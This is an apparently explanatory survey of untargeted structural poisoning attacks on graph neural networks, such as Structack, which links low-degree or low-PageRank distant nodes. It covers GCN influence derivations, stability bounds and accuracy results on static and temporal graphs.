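# Attacks on graph neural networks that link low-degree or low-PageRank nodes, in static and temporal graphs

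## Graph neural networks and attacks that add edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes and edges that join some pairs of nodes. The nodes might be people, papers or bank accounts, and the edges friendships, citations or payments. Each node usually has features, which are numbers describing it, and in some datasets a label, which is the category it belongs to. A GNN computes a representation of each node (a list of numbers) by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. Its output for a node therefore depends on the edges around that node. An attacker who can create edges, for instance by sending friend requests from fake accounts, can change the output for other people without altering those people's own data.

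In some of these attacks, the attacker scores every node by its centrality (how important its position in the graph is) and adds edges between the lowest-scoring nodes. This takes very little computation and requires no access to the model or knowledge of features or labels.

### Two tasks and their scores

In node classification, the model is given the labels of a few nodes and must predict the rest. The usual small example is Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and its label is one of seven classes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a GNN on Cora with the labels of only 20 papers per class and tested it on 1,000 other papers. Its accuracy, the share of test papers it classified correctly, was 81.5%, averaged over 100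 training runs. A neural network with the same word features but no citation links reached 55.1%, so accuracy on this dataset depends heavily on the edges, and false edges could lower it considerably.

Link prediction is the task of predicting which edges exist in a graph or which will appear next. Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec (2019), in *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks*, built a widely used dataset for this task from one month of Wikipedia edits. It contains 157,474 edits by 8,227 editors to the 1,000 most edited pages, and each edit is an edge between an editor and a page. Given all edits up to some moment, the model must predict which page an editor will edit next. The data needs no manual labels because the actual edits serve as the answers. In the usual training procedure, the model learns to give high scores to real interactions and low scores to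 randomly drawn pairs. A false edge in the training data can therefore do damage both by changing a node's neighbourhood and by giving the model a wrong answer to learn.

The usual score for link prediction is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks each true edge among false candidates, and the MRR is the average of 1 divided by the rank over all true edges. If three true edges come 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.53. The measure is most sensitive at the top of the list. Slipping from 1st to 2nd place lowers a true edge's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while slipping from 10th to 100th lowers it by only 0.09.

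An MRR is hard to interpret without knowing which candidates each true edge was ranked against. In *Spear and Shield*, Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) ranked each true edge among 100 random false ones and multiplied the result by 100. On the unattacked Wikipedia data, TGN, a temporal model, scored 80.5, while random ordering would score about 5. In *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs*, Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues (2023) ranked the true page against every possible page, and TGN scored 0.396, or 39.6 on the other scale. The longer candidate list probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the two groups ran separate implementations, but it is reason enough to compare MRRs only within one study.

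### One update, by hand

The model that Kipf and Welling introduced is the graph convolutional network (GCN), and most of the work on static graphs uses it. A GCN consists of layers. In each layer, every node $i$ gets a new representation $h_i$ from the old ones:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i \, \tilde d_j}} \; h_j W\Big), \qquad \tilde d_i = d_i + 1$$

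Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of distinct neighbours of $i$, called its degree. The sum includes $i$ itself, as if each node had an edge to itself (a self-loop), so 1 is added to each degree. $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The fraction, called the degree normalisation, keeps nodes with hundreds of neighbours from getting representations with very large values.

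Suppose, for example, that five papers, A to E, have five citation links: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C and D–E. Each paper has a single feature, which is 1 if the word "gene" occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not.

| Paper | Neighbours | "Gene" | Degree | Degree + 1 | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.283 |
| B | A, C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.192 |
| C | A, B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.192 |
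| D | A, E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.213 |
| E | D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.120 |

We set $W$ to 1 to keep the arithmetic short. No value here is negative, so $\sigma$ has no effect. Paper D's own feature has weight 1/√(3·3) = 0.333, A's has weight 1/√(3·4) = 0.289, and E's has weight 1/√(3·2) = 0.408. All three features are 1, so D's new representation is 0.333 + 0.289 + 0.408 = 1.030. E has more weight than A because E has one neighbour and A has three.

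With one layer, a node's predicted class depends on its immediate neighbours. Kipf and Welling used two layers for Cora, so a paper's predicted class also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

### Degree and PageRank

The last column of the table is the other centrality score that matters here. PageRank comes from web search: *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares it to an idealised surfer who clicks links at random. Imagine a walker who at each step follows a random edge with probability $c$ (0.85 is usual) and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's PageRank is the share of visits it receives in the long run. On a graph of $n$ nodes with undirected edges, it satisfies

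$$\pi_i = \frac{1-c}{n} + c \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{\pi_j}{d_j}$$

so each node passes its score on to its neighbours in equal parts. For paper E the equation gives 0.15/5 + 0.85 × 0.213/2 ≈ 0.120.

By degree, A ranks first and E last, with B, C and D tied in between. PageRank also ranks A first and E last, but it places D above B and C because D is E's only neighbour and so receives all the score E passes on. Such differences tend to be small. If the walker never jumps, the long-run share of visits on a connected undirected graph is exactly proportional to degree, so *Centralities in complex networks* (2021) treats degree as a random-walk measure. Jumps change this. Grolmusz (2012), in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs*, proved that ordinary PageRank matches the degree shares only when all nodes have the same degree, and gave bounds on the gap. For the five papers, the bounds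 put the sum of the absolute differences between 0.016 and 0.2, and the actual figure is 0.066. An attacker who picks the lowest-PageRank nodes will therefore often pick mostly the same nodes as one who picks by degree, so the two attacks are closer to variants of one idea than to independent tests of it.

### What an added edge does

Suppose the attacker uses PageRank to choose one edge to add among the five papers. E has the lowest score and B and C tie for the next lowest, so the new edge might be B–E. Before the attack, E's representation after one layer was 0.5 + 0.408 = 0.908 and B's was 0.289, all of it from A. The new edge raises both degrees by one, which changes every weight involving B or E. E now gets 0.333 from itself, 0.333 from D and nothing from B, for a total of 0.667. B gets 0.250 from A and 0.289 from E, for a total of 0.539. The gap between B and E shrinks from 0.62 to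 0.13, so if they belong to different classes, they are harder for the classifier to distinguish. D also changes, from 1.030 to 0.955, although the attacker added no edge to it.

This calculation kept $W$ fixed, as if training had already finished. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) calls that setting evasion, in which the model trains on clean data and the attacker changes the graph it later makes predictions on. In poisoning, the attacker changes the data before training, so the false edges also affect the learned weights. Poisoning is the more natural assumption for node classification, because the nodes to be classified are usually already in the graph during training, with only their labels missing (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*). A model that makes predictions on a changed graph therefore has to train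 on that graph too.

An attacker who poisons a temporal dataset must also choose which part of it to poison. Lee and colleagues added false edges to the training, validation and test periods. Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) objected in *LoReTTA* that a real attacker often has access only to the training data, so they poisoned only that.

Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. Zügner and colleagues try to change the prediction for one chosen node, either by editing that node's own edges and features or by editing those of other nodes the attacker controls. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* focuses on targeted attacks because they are often harder to detect in real systems. Low-centrality attacks are untargeted, which *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes as trying to lower performance across the entire test set. Their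 damage appears as a drop in overall accuracy or MRR, but an attack could ruin the predictions for a particular group of nodes without changing either number much.

The perturbation rate measures the size of an attack as the number of changed edges divided by the number of edges in the original graph. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) used a rate of 0.05 when comparing low-degree with high-degree endpoints, which allows 253 new edges on its version of Cora (5,069 edges). Lee and colleagues reported their main results at 0.3. On the Wikipedia data, that rate adds roughly 47,000 invented edits, so nearly a quarter of the poisoned dataset is false. The two datasets also count edges differently. A citation link counts once, but an editor who returns to the same page ten times contributes ten edges while gaining one neighbour. In the Wikipedia data, 79% of interactions repeat the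 editor's previous page, so a rate of 0.3 may change who is connected to whom by much more than 30%.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, and papers use the terms for this inconsistently. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) contrasts an attacker who has full knowledge of the model with one who has only its predictions. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reserves "black-box" for attackers who have neither the model's parameters nor the labels, and uses "gray-box" for attackers who have the training data and labels and can train a stand-in model on them. Pal and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box even though their attacker can read the training data. Listing what the attacker can see (the edges, the features and labels, the model) is clearer than using these terms. Hussain and colleagues allow only the edges, which are enough to compute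 degree or PageRank. On a temporal graph, the attacker also needs the timestamps to make the new edges look plausible.

### Graphs that change over time

Cora is a static graph, in which an edge is either present or absent. In a temporal graph, edges also have times. Suppose Ana edits page P at 9:00, Ben edits P at 9:05, and Ana edits page Q at 14:00. A discrete-time graph stores these edits as snapshots, such as a morning graph with the edges Ana–P and Ben–P and an afternoon graph with Ana–Q. This loses the fact that Ana edited P before Ben. A continuous-time graph stores a stream of timestamped edges, (Ana, P, 9:00), (Ben, P, 9:05), (Ana, Q, 14:00), which keeps the order and the gaps. A temporal graph neural network (TGNN) computes node representations that depend on when past interactions took place, so Ana's representation at 10:00 can differ from her representation at 15:00. Her degree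 also changes, from 1 at 10:00 to 2 at 15:00. "Low-degree" therefore has to be defined at a particular time, and a low-degree node may be a user who is rarely active or one who has only just joined.

On static graphs, Hussain and colleagues found that edges between low-centrality nodes lower a GCN's accuracy more than edges between high-centrality nodes do. Lee and colleagues tried the same idea on edge streams and reported "partial effectiveness". The phrase is hard to interpret, partly because the two studies also differ in task and model. The first measured node classification with a GCN, and the second measured link prediction with TGNNs. Almost any false edge also mixes the features of unrelated nodes, so a drop in MRR after a low-centrality attack does not show that low centrality caused it. Testing whether low-centrality edges harm temporal models, and by more than random edges do,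 requires comparing the attack with a random baseline that adds the same number of edges between randomly drawn nodes.

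## The theoretical argument that low-degree neighbours have more influence

Hussain and colleagues designed their attack to link nodes that have few neighbours and lie far apart, and gave a separate theoretical reason for each choice. They justified choosing low-degree nodes by calculating how strongly one node's features affect another node's representation. The calculation is correct for a single GCN layer, but its conclusion needs some qualification for two or more layers.

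### The derivation

Hussain and colleagues start from a GCN with $K$ layers and drop the nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. The layers' weight matrices then multiply together into one matrix that acts at the end, and what remains is $K$ rounds of combining neighbours. If $h_u^{(k)}$ is node $u$'s representation after $k$ rounds and $h_u^{(0)}$ is its input features, then

$$h_u^{(k)} = \sum_{v \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, h_v^{(k-1)}$$

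This formula leaves out the self-loops. Restoring them adds $u$ itself to the sum and replaces $d$ with $\tilde d$.

Next, they differentiate $u$'s final representation with respect to the input features of another node $w$. The derivative measures how much $u$'s representation would change if $w$'s features changed slightly. The rounds never mix one feature with another, so a single feature is enough. Applying the chain rule $K$ times gives one term for each path of $K$ steps from $u$ to $w$, where a path may visit the same node more than once. Each step from $a$ to $b$ contributes a factor $1/\sqrt{d_a d_b}$. Every intermediate node belongs to two steps, so its two square roots combine into $1/d$, while $u$ and $w$ each belong to only one. The result is

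$$J_{uw} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_w}} \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{d_{v_i}}$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_{K-1}$ are the intermediate nodes. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the influence is of order $1/\sqrt{d_u d_w}$, so high-degree nodes have less effect on their neighbours, and that the degree normalisation is the main reason.

If the attacker links two nodes that had one neighbour each, both now have degree 2, or 3 with the self-loop, so in one layer each gives the other a weight of $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 3} = 1/3$. If both nodes had started with 50 neighbours, the weight would be $1/52$, about 17 times smaller.

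Dropping $\sigma$ is a fairly mild simplification. In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) kept $\sigma$ and assumed instead that every path through the network is active with the same probability. On average, this gives the same sum over paths, multiplied by a constant. They also plotted influence in trained GCNs and found it close to the prediction. Hussain and colleagues also kept $\sigma$ in the GCN they used in their experiments.

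### Adding layers can reverse the result

Using $1/\sqrt{d_u d_w}$ alone to compare influence treats the sum over paths as a constant, but high-degree nodes have more paths between them. We derived the next step ourselves, and it does not appear in their paper.

Take the random walker from PageRank, but without the jumps. The probability that it follows a particular path from $u$ to $w$ is $1/d_u$ times the product of $1/d$ over the intermediate nodes. Let $P_K(u \to w)$ be the probability that a walker starting at $u$ is at $w$ after $K$ steps, which is the sum over all such paths. Comparing this with the formula for $J_{uw}$ gives

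$$J_{uw} = \sqrt{\frac{d_u}{d_w}} \; P_K(u \to w)$$

On a connected graph with $m$ edges, the starting node matters less and less as $K$ grows, and the probability of being at $w$ tends to $d_w/2m$. (The graph must not be bipartite, which self-loops guarantee.) The influence therefore tends to

$$J_{uw} \to \frac{\sqrt{d_u d_w}}{2m}$$

which *grows* with both degrees. With self-loops and $n$ nodes, the limit is $\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_w}/(2m+n)$. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, proved the same limit for a GCN whose layers also add their input back to their output. In a connected graph the size of Hussain and colleagues' version of Cora, the two low-degree nodes from the example would have a limiting influence of 0.00024 on each other and the two hubs 0.0041. The factor of 17 is still there, but now it favours the hubs.

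Few people would use a GCN deep enough for this limit to matter, because accuracy falls with depth. On Cora, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.1% with two layers, 69.5% with eight and 28.7% with 64. But the order can change as early as the second layer. This happens in the earlier five-paper example after the attacker adds the edge B–E, so that paper B has both E (degree 2) and A (degree 3) as neighbours.

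| Influence on B | One layer | Two layers | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, linked by the attacker | 0.289 | 0.168 | 0.204 |
| A, an original neighbour | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.235 |

A overtakes E with two layers because A and B have a common neighbour, C, so A's features also reach B through C. A false edge between distant nodes has no such detour. If $u$ and $w$ have no common neighbour, the only two-step paths between them use the new edge once and a self-loop once, and the two-layer influence is

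$$J_{uw} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_w}} \left( \frac{1}{\tilde d_u} + \frac{1}{\tilde d_w} \right)$$

This falls even faster with degree, from 0.222 for the two low-degree nodes to 0.00074 for the two hubs, a ratio of 300. So Hussain and colleagues' claim holds for direct neighbours in shallow networks, and it applies most strongly to the kind of edge their attack adds.

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, started from the same algebra and reached the seemingly opposite result that nodes with more neighbours have *more* influence in an untrained GCN. They assume that a node's neighbours are effectively random, so the paths through each neighbour add up to the same constant. Adding this constant for each of a node's $d$ neighbours and multiplying by a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$ makes the node's influence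 proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The assumption fails for two nodes that the attacker has just linked, because the new edge is the main path between them. It is more reasonable for a node's total influence on all the labelled nodes, which is the quantity Tang and colleagues wanted.

A one-layer example shows how both results can be true. If a hub has 50 neighbours, each of degree three, it influences each neighbour with a weight of 0.070, for a total of 3.50. A node whose only neighbour has degree three influences that neighbour with a weight of 0.354. The hub therefore has less influence on each neighbour but about ten times as much in total.

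The many-layer limit also appears in a debate about why GNNs classify high-degree nodes more accurately. In *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) surveyed 38 papers, five of which attribute the accuracy gap to the growing influence of hubs in deeper networks. Subramonian, Kang and Sun doubt this explanation because the gap already exists with three layers. Their objection concerns the cause of the gap and doesn't affect the algebra above.

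### Other ways of combining neighbours

Hussain and colleagues analysed only the GCN's normalisation and left others to future work. The table below compares them for a single layer. Each entry is the weight that $u$ gives to its new neighbour $w$. A "low" node had one neighbour before the attack, and a "high" node had 50.

| Method | Low $u$, low $w$ | Low $u$, high $w$ | High $u$, low $w$ | High $u$, high $w$ |
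|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.333 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | learned | learned | learned | learned |

A model that averages over a node's neighbours gives each one a weight of $1/\tilde d_u$, which depends only on the degree of the receiving node $u$, so a low-degree neighbour has no more influence than a hub. For this kind of model, Xu and colleagues proved that, on average and under their assumption about $\sigma$, the relative influence of node $w$ on node $u$ over $K$ layers equals the random-walk probability $P_K(u \to w)$. As $K$ grows, this probability tends to $\tilde d_w/(2m+n)$, so hubs end up with the most influence.

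If the model sums neighbours' features without normalisation, the new neighbour always has a weight of 1. It still changes a low-degree node proportionally more than a hub, because it is one of three terms in the low-degree node's sum and one of 52 in the hub's. But influence along longer paths isn't scaled down either, so over $K$ layers it equals the number of $K$-step paths, and hubs have far more of these.

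Attention models compute the weights from the nodes' features, and the weights at each receiving node add up to 1. If the weights are all equal, the result is the mean. A trained model might give a dissimilar neighbour almost no weight, and the false edge would then do little harm whatever the receiving node's degree. It might also give that neighbour most of the weight. The degree argument therefore leads to no firm prediction for attention models, which matters for temporal graphs because many temporal models use attention.

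### What a hub brings with it, and what it passes on

The derivation covers only the influence of $w$'s own features. In a two-layer GCN, $w$ also passes on features from its neighbours, and a hub has many neighbours. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes a simple targeted attack based on this idea, which links the target to the highest-degree node in a random sample, on the grounds that this node can gather the most messages. Hussain and colleagues recommend the opposite.

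A small calculation shows how both choices can make sense. Suppose everything on $u$'s side of the new edge belongs to one class and everything on $w$'s side to another. As before, low-degree endpoints had one neighbour and hubs had 50, and we let all other nodes have three. After two linear GCN layers, the share of $u$'s representation that comes from the other class is:

| | $w$ is low-degree | $w$ is a hub |
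|---|---|---|
| $u$ is low-degree | 34% | 37% |
| $u$ is a hub | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The degree of $w$ hardly matters. A hub gets a smaller weight, but its representation is larger because it sums the features of 50 neighbours, and the two effects roughly cancel. They would not cancel if the hub's neighbours came from many classes. The degree of $u$, however, matters a great deal.

Low-degree endpoints are therefore still the better choice for an untargeted attack, though for a somewhat different reason from the one Hussain and colleagues gave. The attacker wants the nodes at both ends of an edge to be easy to change. An edge between two low-degree nodes replaces about a third of the representation at each end, while an edge from a low-degree node to a hub does so only at the low-degree end. Someone attacking a single target needs to change only that node, so they lose nothing by connecting it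 to a hub.

The attack also harms nodes further away. In the same example, the hub passes the disturbance on to 50 neighbours and the low-degree endpoint passes it on to just one. That one neighbour gets 9% of its representation from the wrong class, while each of the hub's neighbours gets about 0.14%. The totals are similar, at 9% and about 7%, but the hub's disturbance is spread more thinly.

Small disturbances change only predictions that were already close to changing. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) builds this into a model of attacks that alter the features of a few nodes. In the model, a node is misclassified when the altered nodes' combined influence on it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class, divided by how effectively the altered features shift the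 scores. So 9% influence on one neighbour is usually more useful to an attacker than 0.14% on each of 50, unless the correct class has almost no lead for a large fraction of nodes.

A node's total influence on other nodes is, on its own, a poor guide to how much misclassification an attack on it will cause. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) tested an attack that picks nodes by this influence and alters their features. The misclassification rate stopped rising as the alterations became stronger, and the paper's analysis suggests diminishing returns from adding more nodes to the attack.

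### Bounds on how far the output can move

Work on graph filters provides a check that doesn't depend on following individual paths. A spectral graph filter smooths or sharpens the values at a graph's nodes, and one linear GCN layer is an example. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) bounds how much a fixed filter's output can change when the edges change. Let $E$ be the difference between the matrices of normalised edge weights before and after the attack, and let $\lVert E \rVert$ be the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector. Leaving aside the learned weights, the relative change in output is at most $\lVert E \rVert$ for one linear GCN layer and $K\lVert E \rVert$ for $K$ layers.

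They also point out that $\lVert E \rVert$ is at least as large as the largest entry in $E$. A new edge creates an entry of $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_w}$, so linking the two low-degree nodes makes $\lVert E \rVert$ at least 1/3. This directly supports Hussain and colleagues' argument, at least for one layer. The bound guarantees that *some* input features would produce a large change in output, but the features in a real dataset may not.

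The main results are upper bounds, and these show when a filter is safe. The 2020 paper covers rewiring that leaves every node's degree unchanged. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, extended the analysis to edges that an attacker simply adds or deletes. For added edges only, and without self-loops, their theorem becomes

$$\lVert E \rVert \le \max_u \left\{ \frac{a_u}{\sqrt{d'_u \, \delta'_u}} + \frac{\alpha_u}{1-\alpha_u} \sqrt{\frac{d_u}{\delta_u}} \right\}$$

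Here $a_u$ is the number of edges added at $u$, $\delta_u$ is the smallest degree among $u$'s neighbours, and $\alpha_u$ is the largest proportional change in degree at $u$ or any of its neighbours. Primes mark values after the attack. The first term covers the new edges, and the second covers the change in the old edges' weights.

If the attacker links two nodes of degree 50 whose neighbours all have degree 50 too, the bound is 0.040, and the new entry is 0.020. The filter is provably stable in this case. If one of those neighbours had degree 1 instead, the bound would rise to 0.28, although the new edge would be no stronger. Kenlay and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is often loose, especially on graphs with very unequal degrees.

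The theorem also requires $\alpha_u < 1$, which means that no node's degree may double. Giving a degree-1 node one new edge doubles its degree, so the bound doesn't apply to the most extreme low-degree attack. Kenlay and colleagues proved that edits between well-connected nodes are safe if they are spread across the graph, but this doesn't imply that edits between poorly connected nodes are harmful.

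Their experiments come closer to showing that. On random graphs of 100 nodes, they changed 10% of the edges in six ways and measured the effect on a smoothing filter. A gradient-based attack, which searches for the most damaging edits, changed the output most. On graphs with a few hubs and many low-degree nodes, it tended to change edges at the low-degree nodes. A strategy designed to do as little damage as possible changed edges at the hubs. On graphs where all nodes had similar degrees, that strategy no longer had the smallest effect, since there was little difference in degree to use. A low-degree attack should likewise have little advantage over changing random edges on such graphs.

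*ASEHybrid* (2026) has a more recent lemma that changing $K$ edges alters the GCN's normalised matrix by at most a constant times $K/\tilde d_{\min}$, where $\tilde d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree anywhere in the graph. This limit is the same whether the attacker edits hubs or low-degree nodes, so it is less informative about which endpoints to choose. The constant also depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest degree, which is high in any network with hubs.

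All these bounds assume that the filter stays fixed, so they are results about evasion. A model trained on poisoned data might learn to rely less on the edges. The bounds also measure the largest possible change in output rather than the number of wrong predictions. An attacker would maximise $\lVert E \rVert$ by concentrating edges around a few nodes, but would probably cause more errors by spreading them out.

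### Why link distant nodes

A large weight does no harm if the new neighbour belongs to the same class, and it may even help, since a low-degree node has few neighbours to learn from. The second half of Hussain and colleagues' argument is about making the new neighbour misleading.

The argument starts from why GCNs work. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) showed that a GCN layer is a form of Laplacian smoothing, which moves each node's features towards those of its neighbours. Nodes in the same cluster have many links to each other, so smoothing makes their features more alike and the nodes easier to classify. On Cora, adding smoothing to a single-layer network raised its accuracy from 53% to 71%. The benefit depends on nearby nodes usually having the same label, which is why a false edge should join nodes of different classes.

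When an attacker can't see the labels, Hussain and colleagues use distance, the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes, to find nodes from different classes. Real networks tend to contain communities, groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to other nodes. Nodes in the same community tend to be close together and have the same label, so a new edge between distant nodes is likely to connect two communities, and therefore two classes.

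*On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter* (Nguyen, He and Wai, 2021) gives some theoretical support for this with a different argument. It studies smoothing filters on graphs where many edges change, a case that earlier bounds handled poorly, and proves that stability then depends on how much the changes disturb the community structure. This suggests that an attacker with a large budget should add edges between communities, since a filter can remain stable under many changes that leave the communities intact.

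The potential benefit of using distance to choose node pairs depends on the number of classes. With seven classes of equal size, a rough approximation to Cora, two random nodes belong to different classes about 86% of the time. A perfect method for finding cross-class pairs could therefore raise the share only from 86% to 100%. With two equal classes, about half of random edges connect different classes, so a perfect method would double the number of harmful edges. Polblogs, one of the datasets used by Hussain and colleagues, has two classes, so by this reasoning distance could help more there than on Cora.

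Distance is also an imperfect guide to class. One research topic may have several separate communities of papers, and linking two of them would connect distant nodes with the same label. The argument also assumes that linked nodes usually share a label, but in some networks they usually have different labels. Subramonian and colleagues used two such networks, the web datasets Chameleon and Squirrel. In such a network, a distant node might be no more misleading than a node's existing neighbours.

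The two choices are hard to separate. Low-degree nodes are often at the edge of a network, so two of them picked at random tend to be further apart than two hubs. Some of the damage from a low-degree attack may therefore come from the distance between the nodes it links. To isolate the effect of degree, an experiment would have to compare pairs of nodes that differ in degree but are equally far apart and equally likely to have different labels.

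## Experiments on static graphs

Hussain and colleagues tested degree and distance separately before building an attack from both. In each test they added false edges equal to 5% of a graph's real edges, trained a GCN on the altered graph and recorded its accuracy. They used four citation networks (Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed) and Polblogs, a network of political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election.

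### Degree and distance, one at a time

For the degree test, they sorted the nodes by degree and split them into ten equal groups. For every pairing of groups, including each group with itself, they added all the false edges between random nodes of the two groups. Accuracy was higher when both groups had high degrees, and linking low-degree groups tended to do the most damage. The GCN in this test kept the nonlinear function that the derivation had dropped, so degree also had the predicted effect in an ordinary trained model.

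The number of new edges per node varies a lot between datasets. On Cora, each group has about 250 papers, so 253 edges inside one group give each paper two new neighbours on average. A paper that had one real link now has more false neighbours than real ones. On Polblogs, 835 edges inside a group of 122 blogs give each blog nearly 14 new neighbours on average. The least connected blogs are no longer low-degree nodes, so the test is closer to adding many edges to a small part of the graph than to adding a few edges between poorly connected nodes.

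The distance test had ten trials. For each false edge, Hussain and colleagues picked a random node $u$, divided all the nodes into ten equal groups by their distance from $u$, and linked $u$ to a random member of one group. They used the nearest group in the first trial and the farthest in the tenth. Longer edges did more damage, but they probably also ended at lower-degree nodes, which may explain some of the difference. Similarly, the degree test doesn't hold distance fixed, so distance may explain some of its results.

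### How Structack chooses its edges

Hussain and colleagues combined the two findings into an attack called Structack. The attacker may add an edge between any two nodes, up to a budget of $k$ edges. Hussain and colleagues concede that this freedom might not carry over to real attacks. The attack has four steps:

1. Score every node by a centrality measure and take the $2k$ nodes with the lowest scores.
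2. Put the lowest $k$ of these in a set $U_1$ and the other $k$ in a set $U_2$.
3. Pair each node in $U_1$ with a different node in $U_2$ so that the total similarity of the pairs is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest one-to-one pairing, does this exactly.
4. Add an edge between the two nodes of each pair.

An example graph has eight papers, four on genetics and four on physics. The genetics paper G is linked to g1, g2 and g3, and g1 and g2 are also linked to each other. The physics papers H, h1, h2 and h3 are linked in the same way, and a single link joins G to H. G and H have degree 4, g3 and h3 have degree 1, and the other four papers have degree 2.

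With a budget of two edges, the attacker needs four nodes. The two papers of degree 1 come first and form $U_1$. Four papers tie for the remaining two places, so suppose the attacker takes g1 and h1 as $U_2$. If distance is the measure of dissimilarity, the choice depends on these distances:

| | g1 | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| g3 | 2 | 3 |
| h3 | 3 | 2 |

Pairing g3 with g1 and h3 with h1 gives a total distance of 4, while pairing g3 with h1 and h3 with g1 gives 6. Structack therefore adds the second pair of edges. Both connect genetics to physics, although the attacker knows nothing about the topics. If the tie had been broken in favor of g1 and g2, one of the two new edges would have stayed within genetics. Ties like this are common when nodes are scored by degree, and using PageRank breaks many of them.

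Random edges would often cross topics too, since 15 of the 19 unlinked pairs of papers (79%) are cross-topic. But 6 of the 19 pairs include G or H, the two papers whose representations are hardest to change, and Structack avoids those pairs.

If the graph has at least $2k$ nodes, each chosen node gets exactly one false edge. On Cora, the 253 false edges connect 506 papers, a fifth of the graph. This spreads the damage much more widely than the preliminary degree test did.

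Hussain and colleagues tried five centrality measures. Besides degree and PageRank, these were betweenness (how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through the node), closeness (how short its distances to all other nodes are) and eigenvector centrality (which is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly). For similarity, they used three measures:

- Distance treats nodes as less similar the farther apart they are.
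- Katz similarity counts paths of every length between two nodes and gives longer paths less weight.
- Community similarity first divides the graph into communities with the Louvain method, an algorithm that looks for densely connected groups. The similarity of two nodes is then the density of edges between their communities.

Including random selection and random pairing, there are six ways to choose nodes and four ways to pair them, which gives 24 combinations. The random baseline uses both random selection and random pairing.

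### Accuracy after the attack

For each dataset, Hussain and colleagues split the nodes randomly five times, using 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They trained the GCN from five random initialisations on each poisoned graph. The perturbation rate was again 5%. They ranked the 24 combinations by accuracy across the datasets and found no significant difference among the best seven, which use degree or PageRank with any of the three similarity measures, or betweenness with Katz similarity.

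The table gives accuracies in percent. The gain is the random baseline's accuracy minus Structack's, in percentage points. The ranges cover the seven best combinations.

| Dataset | Edges added | Clean | Random | Structack | Gain over random | PGD | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 183 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.3–71.9 | 0.8–1.3 | 63.8 | 69.2 |
| Cora | 253 | 83.4 | 80.6 | 78.4–79.0 | 1.6–2.2 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
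| Cora-ML | 399 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 80.1–80.5 | 1.7–2.2 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| Polblogs | 835 | 94.7 | 83.6 | 75.3–78.9 | 4.7–8.3 | 83.3 | 77.0 |
| Pubmed | 2,216 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.1–84.8 | 1.1–1.8 | 82.6 | did not finish |

PGD and Metattack are the two gradient-based attacks that did best against the GCN. Both use all the node features and some of the labels. Metattack searches for the edge changes that most damage a surrogate model after training. PGD also needs the victim model's parameters.

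The Cora test set has about 1,990 papers. Random edges made the GCN misclassify about 57 more of them, and the best version of Structack made it misclassify about 100 more. Structack therefore did about 75% more damage than random edges, although the difference is only about two points of accuracy. The results on Cora-ML are nearly the same. On Pubmed, random edges lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, and Structack lowered it by about three to four times as much.

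Each of the seven combinations beat the random baseline in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test ($p < 0.01$ after correction for multiple comparisons). Hussain and colleagues picked the seven after seeing the accuracies, which makes them look slightly better than they are. But on Cora the gain is at least three times the reported spread between runs (about 0.5 points), so selection alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

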